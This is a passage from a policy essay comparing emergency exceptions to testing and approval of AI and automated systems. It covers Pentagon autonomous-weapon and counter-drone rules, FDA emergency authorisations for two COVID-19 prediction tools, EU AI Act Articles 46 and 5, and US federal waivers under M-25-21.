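- Operators must have displays they can readily understand and adequate training.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the officials must determine that the testing, training and legal review are adequate.

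Patriot would probably be exempt from both approvals, because the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied sites against sudden or massed attacks. Many counter-drone weapons would also qualify. Exempt weapons still need testing, but no senior official has to confirm that the tests were good enough. So the weapons that leave their operators the least time to intervene can get less scrutiny in advance, whereas a policy of stricter checks for short-notice systems would give them more.

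- Counterpoint: the exemption may reflect lower expected harm. These weapons fire at missiles and drones around a fixed site, whereas a weapon that hunts for targets over a wide area could attack the wrong people. But the Tornado's crew died because a purely defensive weapon took them for a missile.

### The waiver for urgent military need

The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. The testing requirement is in a separate section that the waiver does not appear to cover, so a weapon that skips the senior review should still be tested. However, senior officials don't have to look at the results before troops use it.

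The waiver is narrower than it sounds, and it keeps more of the ordinary checks than some emergency rules. But it doesn't distinguish a need that arose last week from one that planners had foreseen for years, and it doesn't seem to require a full review once the weapon is in use. The Barrier Removal Board may offer officials another way around the directive.

Outsiders can't easily check how often the department uses the waiver. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the department has shared little about how it applies the directive. Legislative text collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the defense secretary to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. This would make it harder for a temporary waiver to become permanent unnoticed, although a weapon could be in use for up to a month before Congress learned of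 the waiver.

In NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The department doesn't appear to have announced a new version since. It may have missed the deadline or finished an update without publicising it. Until a new text appears, outsiders can't know whether the testing rules or the waiver will change, and the 2023 version is the best guide to both.

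In a letter that June, US senator Gallego (2026) raised the Patriot problem with the department. He asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from hitting American troops, and whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He also raised a danger that was not part of the 2003 incidents: an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident, hoping that the host country would then restrict American bases or flights. Tests against ordinary air traffic would do little to measure that risk, because an enemy would look for inputs that the tests had left out.

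### Faster approval for counter-drone systems

Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to get counter-drone systems into use faster at US bases and other sites. These systems include sensors, radio jammers and lasers, and some use AI to choose targets. A base gets very little notice, since a drone may be overhead within minutes of being detected. But commanders already know that drones will come, so they plan for the urgency.

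The delays he wanted to reduce were real. The Pentagon's inspector general had found that a large percentage of installations lacked approval to use counter-drone systems, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The paperwork also differed drastically between the services, so an Air Force base and an Army base could face different procedures for the same jammer, which is hard to justify on safety grounds.

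The table groups the memorandum's measures by how they affect checks. It draws on ExecutiveGov and the department's release, reprinted as *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026).

| Measure | Effect on checks | Evidence still required |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse other services' approvals and test results | Removes duplicates | An earlier test or approval that bears on the same threat |
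| No repeat weapons safety review without a material change that creates new risk | Removes duplicates | One review of the same system, configuration and use |
| Interim, conditional or time-limited approval | Defers part of the process | Tests that point to low or manageable risk |
| Legal review, generally within 10 days | Speeds up a check | The full review, once lawyers have the necessary information |
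| Network approval in days or weeks | Speeds up a check | Earlier testing and validation |
| Delay counted as a risk | Puts pressure on whoever does the check | None of its own |

If an official doesn't answer a request within 30 days, the applicant must tell Hegseth's office, but the request is not automatically approved. The memorandum does not change the existing rules on when troops may act against drones.

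If the Army has properly reviewed a jammer, an identical review by the Navy mostly adds delay. Skipping it can also free resources for better tests. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a joint task force, JIATF-401, will hold the shared hazard assessments and technical data. The task force adopted standard testing guidelines in March, which should make it easier for one service to trust another's results.

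It is hard to decide what counts as the same use. Suppose the Army tests a jammer at a remote desert range, and an Air Force base beside a commercial airport then wants it. The system, its configuration and its purpose are the same, but the desert test can't show whether the jammer interferes with airliners' navigation, because no airliners were there. An official in a hurry might easily overlook this, since nobody has changed the jammer. The Patriot criteria failed in a similar way, when the Army used generic settings where many friendly aircraft were flying. A sensible rule would treat a new location as a material change unless someone had shown that the difference didn't matter.

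The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civilian air-safety regulator, can catch some of these cases within the United States. Under an agreement that five departments announced in November, it will assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict the surrounding airspace if it still sees a danger, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). The departments haven't published the agreement, so its details are hard to judge.

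An interim approval lets operators use a system while officials complete the longer-term documentation. The system must still be tested first, so an interim approval is stricter than the US banking guidance, which can allow use before validation when the need is urgent. The added risk is small if officials only have to write up finished tests, but larger if they are still waiting for results on matters such as how the system behaves in heavy rain.

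"Manageable" is also too generous a description. Even 30 trials without a dangerous mistake would rule out only error rates above about 10%. The public accounts give no minimum number of trials or maximum error rate. They also list time-limited approval as one of three options, so an interim approval apparently doesn't need an expiry date. Without one, the remaining checks could slip as the Navy's certifications did.

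Counting delay as a risk is reasonable in principle, and the inequality in the first section also counts it. Hegseth also told commanders to weigh the risk of using a system alongside the risk of delay.

An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to JIATF-401, whose job includes clearing obstacles, but the accounts mention no similar duty for an official who approves a system on weak evidence. Most people would find it easier to approve under those conditions. Hegseth could correct this imbalance by requiring a short signed note with every interim approval, listing the tests done, the tests outstanding and the deadline for finishing them.

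His corrected copy, dated 5 November, doesn't seem to change any of this. The revisions that Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* mainly concern lawyers' roles. Completed legal reviews now reach the department's general counsel through JIATF-401's legal adviser instead of through a deputy general counsel, and the corrected copy omits a line about that deputy helping to coordinate a fielding review.

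An incident in Texas shows that the tests need to cover target identification and safety around civilian aircraft. On 9 February 2026, border officers used a Pentagon laser at Fort Bliss to shoot down what they thought were drug cartels' drones. The Cipher Brief reports that the targets were metallic party balloons and that the FAA temporarily closed the airspace around El Paso's airport the next day. In November, Hegseth cited the southern border as proof that such lasers can work "rapidly and safely alongside civilian aviation".

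Shooting a balloon does little harm, but the mistake is the same kind as the one in 2003. The laser evidently worked, but someone had misidentified the target. A test that counts only destroyed drones can't detect that problem, so testers also have to send balloons, birds and light aircraft past the whole team, including the operators, and count how often the team holds fire. Hegseth's memorandum does require more than working hardware, since a system counts as a success only if operators have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely.

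### A replacement for "ready on paper"

Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up on 30 September 2026, is meant to create a new command for drones and other autonomous weapons by 1 October 2027. In a letter of 19 October, reported by MeriTalk, its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that the commanders in charge of each region must be able to use them in combat. The department will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in large numbers and which to drop.

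The promise has a lot of merit. A paper declaration can hide gaps like those that made the National Guard brigades' readiness reports so misleading in 1990, and a commander's own troops will find problems that a contractor's demonstration avoids. West and Strasiser also attach a consequence to failure, which was missing when exercises repeatedly exposed problems with Patriot's identification friend or foe (IFF) system.

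But of the three kinds of evidence, only competitions and exercises can come before a weapon enters service, since combat results come after troops have started to depend on it. If a system goes to war on the strength of a competition and gets its real test in combat, the department has deferred the check. The letter doesn't give a date for the start of operational testing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists deadlines from a further memorandum, issued on 30 November, for guidance to the forces, robotics careers, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but none for a test.

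Combat performance can also mislead. Patriot hit most of the missiles it fired at in 2003, so a commander who judged it by interceptions would have kept it and bought more. A useful measure would also have covered the thousands of friendly flights it had to leave alone. West and Strasiser haven't published pass marks, and it isn't clear whether mistaken attacks will count against a system as heavily as missed targets.

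It is also unclear whether the testers will be independent. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a joint task force for autonomous warfare as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. If the same people run all three, they will be under pressure to pass the systems they are about to deploy. NATO avoids this in its certifying exercises by not letting the headquarters being tested help design the test.

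The department could keep better records by noting, for each weapon, who tested it, in what conditions, how many times it correctly held fire and when the result expires. A commander who receives the weapon at short notice could then compare the test conditions with her own and know, before the first alarm, whether it had been tested in airspace as crowded as hers.

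## Medical AI in the COVID-19 emergency

When COVID-19 appeared, hospitals had no AI tools that had been tested on patients with the disease. Intensive care units were filling up, and doctors wanted to know which patients would get worse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews medical devices, including many kinds of software, before companies can sell them. In an emergency, it can issue an *emergency use authorisation*, a form of interim approval that lets hospitals use a device sooner. The FDA publishes much of the evidence behind these decisions, so outsiders can check them far more easily than they can check the Pentagon's waivers.

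Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) counted more than 400 emergency use authorisations for COVID-19 by 8 March 2021, for products ranging from ventilators to vaccines. Very few were for AI. In the autumn of 2020, *AI tool gains FDA emergency approval to help treat COVID-19 patients* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that "just a few" AI models had been authorised to help doctors diagnose or treat the disease.

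### The emergency standard and the ordinary one

The US health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify emergency use. The FDA then has to reach four conclusions, the last three of which FDLI's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021) contrasts with ordinary approval:

- The disease can be serious or life-threatening.
- It is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective".
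- The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
- There is no adequate, approved and available alternative. An approved product that is in short supply doesn't count as available, according to LexisNexis' *FDA Emergency Use Authorizations*.

How much more an ordinary review demands depends on the route. MedDeviceGuide, an unofficial guide for manufacturers, compares them roughly as follows:

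| Route | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| Emergency use | The device may be effective |
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale |
| De Novo (new kinds of device with low or moderate risk) | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval (the riskiest devices) | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |

Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, where the company mainly compares its device with an older one, and not under the "reasonable assurance" standard that people often contrast with the emergency standard, "may be effective". None of these standards sets a general pass mark, such as the share of cases that a warning system must catch. Two tools from 2020 show how much more uncertainty the emergency standard lets the FDA accept in practice.

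### CLEWICU: no COVID-19 patients in the test

CLEWICU, made by the Israeli company CLEW Medical, reads the records of intensive care patients and warns staff when a patient is likely to need a breathing tube within eight hours, or drugs to support the circulation. The FDA (2020) authorised it for emergency use in a letter of 26 May 2020.

CLEW developed the software on records from two Massachusetts hospitals, dating from 2006 to 2017. It then tested the software on records from two hospitals in another health system, WakeMed, from December 2019 to March 2020. Neither set included COVID-19 patients, as the FDA told doctors in its *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020). The results below come from that fact sheet and the software's manual, CLEW Medical's *CLEWICU* (2020).

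| Warning | Cases caught | Alerts that were correct | Typical warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient will need a breathing tube | 53.7% | 4.7% | 3.9 hours |
| Patient will need circulation drugs | 56.9% | 18.5% | 3.7 hours |

The percentages and their margins of error are consistent with a test that had only 54 breathing-tube cases, of which the software caught 29. The true share it catches could easily be as low as 40%. It also gave about 20 false alerts for every correct one. If a nurse spent ten minutes checking each alert (an invented figure), each correct warning would take about three and a half hours of staff time in an already overstretched unit.

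These results assume that the hospital connects the software to all 80 data items it uses. With 26 of them, the software caught only 26% of breathing-tube cases. A hospital that rushed the installation and connected only part of its records could therefore end up with a much worse tool than the one the FDA had reviewed.

The FDA tried to compensate with conditions. Staff had to be trained and to use CLEWICU alongside normal monitoring and their own judgment. CLEW had to report any harm it learned of and get the FDA's agreement before changing the software. It could not advertise the product as safe or effective, though it claimed "high sensitivity with state-of-the-art precision" in its manual, on the page before the results above.

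The FDA also waived its quality-system rules, which govern how a company designs, checks and produces a device. On 2 June, a week after the authorisation, CLEW told the agency that the company's test results needed correcting. The FDA (2020) approved new tables on 30 June, but its approval letter did not include the size of the error. Quality-system rules exist partly to prevent such mistakes, but there is no evidence that the waiver caused this one.

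The finding that CLEWICU had no adequate alternative is also debatable. In its fact sheet, the FDA mentioned several other products, including some that use early warning scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs. The FDA reasoned that these scores detect deterioration in general but don't predict the two specific events that CLEWICU predicts. That difference is real, but a regulator that defines a product's purpose narrowly enough can nearly always find that no alternative exists. The FDA also did not compare CLEWICU's accuracy with that of a simple score in the fact sheet.

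### COViage: the right patients, but few of them

COViage, from the Californian company Dascena, received its authorisation on 24 September 2020. It uses a patient's age, sex and five vital signs to predict whether the patient will need a ventilator or circulation drugs during the hospital stay.

Dascena had better-matched evidence than CLEW. It tested COViage on adults with COVID-19 who entered three hospitals between 1 March and 3 June 2020, and none of those hospitals had supplied training data. The counts below for the ventilator prediction are calculated from the percentages and confidence intervals in Dascena's *COViage Instructions for Use*.

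| | Later needed a ventilator | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Marked "High Risk" | 18 | 79 |
| Marked "Not High Risk" | 7 | 82 |

COViage caught 18 of the 25 patients who needed a ventilator, or 72%, but with so few patients the true share could be anywhere from 54% to 90%. It flagged just over half of all patients, and flagging the same number at random would have caught about 13 of the 25. Of the patients marked "High Risk", 19% needed a ventilator, compared with 8% of those marked "Not High Risk". This difference is useful, but it is weak evidence for deciding who gets the last intensive care bed.

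In its *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020) for COViage, the FDA judged the risk of missing a patient to be low, partly because the software sends no negative alerts. But COViage displays "Not High Risk" beside a patient's name, and seven patients who ended up on ventilators had that label. The label never changes during a stay because COViage scores each patient only once. The FDA (2020) warned in its authorisation letter that older results may become less relevant as a patient's condition changes.

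Dascena also ran a trial with 197 COVID-19 patients at five US hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the algorithm did better than an early warning score, a comparison missing from CLEWICU's fact sheet. But better predictions don't necessarily lead to better treatment, and neither company appears to have shown that its alerts saved lives.

### What happened afterwards

CLEW applied for ordinary clearance on 18 March 2020, before it received the emergency authorisation. The FDA granted the clearance 297 days later, on 9 January 2021. The emergency authorisation let hospitals use the software about seven and a half months before the ordinary clearance.

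The FDA later cleared CLEWICU for predicting circulation problems, but CLEW seems to have lost or dropped the breathing-tube warning. Innolitics, a company that summarises FDA clearances, gives results for the circulation warning and for a new one that identifies low-risk patients, but none for breathing tubes. The breathing-tube warning was the less accurate half of the original software and the half most obviously relevant to COVID-19. It isn't clear whether the FDA objected to it or CLEW withdrew it.

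CLEW received a second clearance in January 2024, after tests on more than 11,600 patient stays. According to Innolitics' *CLEWICU System*, the software caught 63% of circulation problems in one set of records and 69% in another, but only 12% of its alerts were correct in the first set and 10% in the second. Even an ordinary review can therefore pass a tool whose alerts are mostly wrong, so the emergency standard can't fully explain CLEWICU's false alarms.

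Neither emergency authorisation had a fixed expiry date. The FDA can revoke an authorisation early, for example to protect public health. Otherwise it lasts until the health secretary ends the declaration that allowed it, which is separate from the general public health emergency. The general emergency expired on 11 May 2023, but both tools still appeared in the 8 November 2023 version of the FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs*.

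On 29 June 2026 the health secretary decided that the circumstances no longer justified emergency use of COVID-19 devices. The declarations, and the authorisations that depend on them, end on 26 December 2026, according to the FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*. The FDA does not intend to object if a company keeps distributing its device after that date while its application for ordinary review is pending, provided the agency has accepted the application by then.

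There is no sign that COViage ever obtained ordinary clearance. Its emergency authorisation will have lasted more than six years based on data from patients in the spring of 2020, before vaccines and later variants changed who became seriously ill.

The conditions of CLEW's authorization did not require the company to repeat its test on COVID-19 patients, although thousands of them soon filled American hospitals. The duty to report harm was a poor substitute for a new test. Staff can see when a ventilator breaks, but if software fails to warn them about a patient who then gets worse, they will probably blame the disease.

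### Three studies of hurried medical AI

Researchers elsewhere were building models much faster than regulators could review them. Michael Roberts and colleagues looked for papers from January to early October 2020 that used AI to detect COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. Their 2021 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence* started with 2,212 papers. Initial screening left 415, of which 62 passed a check for properly documented methods. The reviewers judged none of the models ready for use with patients.

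Many of the faults were in the data. Some teams unknowingly used a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five as their examples of patients without COVID-19, while their COVID-19 images came from adults. A model can score very well on such data by learning to tell children from adults. Other teams combined public collections that had images in common, so the same image could appear in both the training and test data.

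Laure Wynants and colleagues covered a wider field in a "living" review in the *BMJ*, first published in April 2020 and updated as new papers appeared. The fourth update included 731 new models or tests of existing ones, from papers up to February 2021. Of these, 606 were meant to predict who would catch COVID-19 or how patients would fare. The reviewers rated 545 of the 606 at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. The most common problem was too few patients.

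They also found that, in the sounder studies, new models had C-indexes of 0.77 to 0.93, while tests on other patients gave 0.56 to 0.78. The C-index is the chance that a model ranks a patient who later gets worse above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two ranges cover different models, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much any particular model declined. A few models still performed well in later tests, including one from the British ISARIC group that predicts deterioration in hospital.

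Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied the Deterioration Index, a product from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Many hospitals already had the index, which scores each patient from 0 to 100, but it was not designed for COVID-19. The team calculated the scores for 392 hospital stays by COVID-19 patients outside intensive care between 9 March and 20 May 2020. In 103 of these stays, the patient later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died.

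The index ranked patients fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a measure much like the C-index. At one high cut-off, 74% of the patients it flagged deteriorated, typically a day later, but it caught only 39% of all those who deteriorated. A doctor could therefore take a high score seriously but couldn't treat a lower one as reassurance. The study covered one hospital in the first wave and did not test whether seeing the scores changed anyone's treatment.

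Research on medical AI was often poor even before the pandemic. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues reviewed AI prediction models published in 2018 and 2019 across many areas of medicine. They rated 87% of the analyses at high risk of bias, compared with 90% of the 606 in the COVID-19 review. The comparison is rough because the two reviews cover different kinds of models. Still, it suggests that the emergency did less to lower the quality of the research than to make people want to use it sooner.

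### Doing the work before the emergency

A company can send its data to the FDA before an emergency, in a *pre-emergency-use submission*. Reviewers can then point out gaps in the data before patients need the product. The submission doesn't allow anyone to use the product, but if the health secretary later makes an emergency-use declaration, the FDA can base its decision on evidence it has already seen.

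US law also lets government bodies stockpile a product while they wait for an authorisation, as the FDA's January 2017 guidance *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* explains. Together, these arrangements resemble standing verification for a reserve system. The FDA was still directing companies to the guidance in August 2026.

Emergency powers also remain in use outside COVID-19. According to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*, the health secretary found in August 2025 that there was a significant potential for an emergency involving the New World screwworm, a parasite that eats living flesh. The secretary can therefore act before an emergency begins. Another declaration, recorded in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on 31 August 2026 and covers life-threatening combat risks to US troops.

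Early submission would have let Dascena test COViage on patients with influenza and other kinds of pneumonia, check that it worked with each hospital's records and prepare the staff training before the pandemic. The only large question left in March 2020 would have been whether the predictions also held for COVID-19. There was even less reason to wait for an emergency with CLEWICU, because intensive care patients needed breathing tubes long before 2020.

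- Counterpoint: somebody has to pay for this work, and the emergency may never come. A company with no customers in view has little reason to prepare a submission and keep it up to date unless a government funds it.

A *predetermined change control plan* addresses a different delay, the time the FDA takes to review each update. In the plan, the company describes which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without another application, provided the new version passes the agreed tests.

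Congress gave these plans a clear legal basis in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The reissued version appears to be current.

CLEW might, for example, have promised to retrain its models on records from each new hospital and to release a version only if it caught at least 60% of 200 cases not used in training. Such a commitment would go further than the Pentagon's continuous authorisation, which checks how developers produce and secure an update but not necessarily how well the new model performs.

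These plans suit expected changes, such as a new scanner or another year's data. They are of little use for unexpected ones, because the changes generally have to keep the device within its existing intended use. A plan written in 2019 could have covered retraining on more pneumonia patients, but probably not a new claim that the device could predict the course of a then-unknown disease.

### Whether the lower standard was worth it

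The case for the emergency standard is easy to understand, because ordinary review would have kept CLEWICU from hospitals until January 2021, after two large waves of COVID-19. Both tools were software that could not injure anyone directly, and staff still had their monitors and their own judgment. The FDA also told doctors how often the tools were wrong, so hospitals could decline to use them.

Nobody knew how much waiting harmed the patients. When the bank's assistant went down, everyone could see that customers could not report fraud, so *D*, the daily harm from delay, was fairly clear. With CLEWICU, *D* depended on whether its warnings helped patients, which a fuller test would have measured. If the warnings made no difference to treatment, *D* was zero and there was no reason to hurry.

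The reviews by Roberts and Wynants can't show that the emergency standard failed, although they seem to support the sceptics. Most of the models they examined were research projects that never received an authorisation, and many never reached a patient. A high risk of bias also makes a study unreliable without showing that its model is harmful. If anything, the reviews are a good reason to have a regulator check models before hospitals use them, even against a low standard. The FDA made no such check of Epic's index before hospitals started relying on it for COVID-19 patients.

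Comparing patients treated under emergency and ordinary authorisations cannot settle the matter either, because too few AI tools received an emergency authorisation and their makers published too little about what happened afterwards.

Letting hospitals start early seems defensible only if the missing test follows soon afterwards, and in 2020 it could have. To measure a catch rate of about 72% to within ten percentage points, Dascena needed roughly 77 patients who went on to need a ventilator, and it had 25. At Michigan's single hospital, 103 patients deteriorated in ten weeks, by a somewhat broader definition. The FDA could have authorised COViage for four months, required a larger test within that time and let the authorisation lapse if the results were poor or never arrived.

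## Exceptions for urgent use in European and United States civil rules

The *EU AI Act* (2024) requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to show that a system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy before it goes on sale or into use. This process is called a *conformity assessment*. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not govern waivers like the Pentagon's.

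For most high-risk uses, the developer carries out the conformity assessment itself. The main exception is biometric systems such as face recognition, which need an independent assessor unless the developer has fully applied official technical standards. These rules appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act. A developer must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. An independent assessor's certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years, but the Act sets no such limit for a self-assessment.

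### Article 46: use before the assessment is finished

Article 46 lets a country use a high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete. The ordinary version works as follows:

1. Someone sends a justified request to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces product rules.
2. The regulator decides whether there are exceptional reasons to agree. These can be public security, people's lives and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets.
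3. It must also conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements.
4. It can then allow use within its own country for a limited period, while the developer finishes the assessment "without undue delay". The Act gives no maximum number of days.
5. It informs the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 days, the permission stands. If one does, the Commission consults the country and decides whether the regulator must withdraw it.

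The third step is odd because the regulator has to conclude that a system complies before anyone has finished the process meant to demonstrate compliance. As written, Article 46 is therefore much stricter than the FDA's "may be effective" standard and close to the single-standard answer in the first section.

A regulator with one afternoon can do little more than read the developer's documents. Even that may be more outside scrutiny than usual, since most high-risk systems never need a regulator's approval. A developer that has nearly finished its self-assessment might find it easier to complete the work than to ask for an exception.

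Police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without first getting permission if there are exceptional reasons of public security or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. Protecting the environment or a factory isn't enough by itself. They must request permission during or after the use "without undue delay", but the Act sets no deadline in hours.

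If the regulator refuses, the authorities using the system must stop immediately and discard all its results. This remedy is useful when officers haven't yet acted on a list of suspects the system produced, but much less useful when the software has already sent an ambulance to the wrong address.

Article 46 is an exception only to the article on conformity assessment. Read literally, it doesn't excuse anyone from the Act's other duties, such as registering most high-risk systems in an EU database before use.

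### Article 5: 24 hours to ask

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans police from identifying people in public places with live biometric systems, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. The exceptions are finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing such use. Police then need approval for each use from a court or an independent authority.

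In an urgent case, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete all the data and results.

| | Article 46, permission first | Article 46, start first | Article 5, start first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone with a justified request | Police and civil protection authorities | Police |
| What they postpone | Completing the conformity assessment | The assessment and permission to go without it | Approval for this particular use |
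| Deadline for asking | Before use | "Without undue delay" | 24 hours |
| If the answer is no | They can't start | Stop and discard the results | Stop and delete the data and results |

The two articles address different questions. A court applying Article 5 decides whether using face recognition is necessary and proportionate in a particular case. It does not have to measure how often the software identifies the wrong person, which the conformity assessment covers. Police with a new, unassessed system could therefore need both exceptions for the same operation.

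Article 5 gives police a reason to prepare. Before they can get approval, they must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is a study of how the system could affect people's rights. The urgency clause lets them postpone registering the system, but it doesn't mention postponing this assessment. A police force that hasn't started one will struggle to support a request due within 24 hours. The assessment is the nearest thing in either article to standing verification, although it concerns people's rights more than the software's error rate.

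### Whether anyone can have used these exceptions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics and emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation left Article 46 and the urgency clauses in Article 5 unchanged.

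Article 46 applies from 2 August 2026, the general start date given in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, because it is in a different part of the Act from the postponed duties. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk and set its requirements do not apply yet. Until they do, nobody needs an exception from assessing a system against them, so it is very unlikely that anyone has used Article 46.

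Article 46 could first be used in practice on 2 December 2027. The August 2028 date hardly matters, because the exceptions for AI in regulated products come from those products' own laws, not Article 46.

Many older systems won't need the exception even after the duties begin. A developer that put a system on the market before then can keep selling the same design without a conformity assessment until it makes a significant change. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A rescue service could therefore buy dispatch software in November 2027 and keep it ready for more than two and a half years without one.

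Article 5's restrictions on live biometric identification, by contrast, have applied since 2 February 2025, so police in a country with the necessary law could already have used the 24-hour clause. About a year after the bans began, no authority had announced any enforcement action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The absence of announced enforcement doesn't show how often police have started before requesting authorisation. The annual national reports must give the number of decisions on requests and their results, but the Act doesn't require them to count these urgent cases separately.

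### The US memorandum and its waivers

The United States has no equivalent law covering both companies and public bodies. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. It covers agencies' own use of AI, but not national security systems.

The strictest rules are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum gave agencies a year to put seven minimum practices in place:

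- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world results
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and harm during use
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight
- offer people a way to appeal
- consult users and the public

An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model must test it another way, such as by sending it questions and examining the answers. If a high-impact system doesn't meet the required practices, the agency must stop using it.

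The agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess the system's risks in its setting and find in writing that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical agency operations. The agency must track its waivers, report them to OMB and publish a summary with the reasons.

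Urgency is not itself a listed ground, but it fits both of them. If a three-day test would leave people stranded on roofs, it increases the risk to safety and obstructs a rescue. The first ground is a verbal version of the inequality in the first section and has the same weakness.

It is unclear how many waivers agencies have granted or for which systems. Even a reliable total would need careful reading, because a low number could mean that agencies test nearly everything or that they class few systems as high-impact and so rarely need a waiver. Small, short pilot projects can also be exempt from the practices without a waiver.

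### A flood tomorrow

Suppose that one evening in January 2028, a river is twelve hours from flooding a town. A company offers the rescue service new software that reads and ranks emergency calls so that boats go first to the people in most danger. The service has never tried the software, and the developer hasn't finished its conformity assessment.

In the EU, software that sets priorities for sending out emergency services is high-risk. In the United States, it would almost certainly be high-impact if a federal agency used it. M-25-21 would not cover a county fire department, because it binds only federal agencies.

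| | EU civil protection authority | US federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who can approve use tonight | The authority itself | The agency's chief AI officer |
| What they need first | An imminent threat to life | A risk assessment and a written finding |
| Who reviews the decision | The national regulator, during or after the flood | OMB receives a report |
| What happens to the missing check | The developer must complete it without undue delay | The waiver can remove it |
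| If the decision was wrong | The regulator refuses permission and use stops | The officer can revoke the waiver |

The American rule requires more thought before the software is used in a flood, because someone has to explain in writing why skipping the test is safer than doing it. The European rule has better follow-up, with an outside regulator and an assessment that the developer still has to finish. But other countries have 15 days to object to the regulator's permission, and the flood may last only four, so the software may have ranked every call before that period ends.

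Neither rule specifies which tests the rescue service should run in its twelve hours. At the speed of the bank's automated test, the software could rank 299 recorded calls from earlier floods in under an hour. A perfect score would be good evidence of an error rate below 1%, provided the old calls resemble tomorrow's.

Deciding the right answer for each old call takes the most time. If an experienced dispatcher needs five minutes per call (an invented figure), 299 calls take about 25 hours of work. Three dispatchers could finish in a little over eight hours, but they have other work to do on the night before a flood. If they had prepared the answers the previous summer, the service could finish testing the software by seven in the evening and still have eleven hours to decide whether to use it.

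### No duty to check emergency systems early

Neither the AI Act nor M-25-21 requires a rescue service to do that work in the summer. The AI Act gives the Commission 11 criteria for deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list, including how independently the system acts, how many people it could harm and whether the harm is reversible. None of the criteria is how soon somebody might need the system. M-25-21 similarly defines high-impact AI by its effects on people.

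Both the European and American rules require checks before ordinary use, and these requirements cover some emergency systems. Under the European rules, if the company sells its software to the rescue service in the summer of 2028, it must complete the conformity assessment before the sale, even if the next flood is years away. But if the rescue service writes its own software and leaves it on a server, it has arguably not put the software into service yet, so the duty may not arise until there is a flood, when the service can use the exception. The American testing duty is also tied to deployment, so an agency can leave a reserve system untested until it wants to use it.

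A service that waits until a flood to buy a system can therefore postpone the full check, which it would have had to complete before use if it had bought early. Neither exception requires the applicant to explain why it didn't prepare. A European regulator could ask, since the request has to be justified, but under Article 46 permission doesn't depend on the answer.

Earlier testing should not be a condition of the urgent exception, because people stranded on a roof shouldn't lose a useful tool if an official forgot to test it last summer. A duty to prepare would work better if it applied before the emergency. A government could require services that face recurring hazards to keep a set of old cases with agreed answers, and have an inspector check every year that the set is up to date. The exception would then still be available in an emergency, and the service could use the cases to test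 the software.

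## Staged release: GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026

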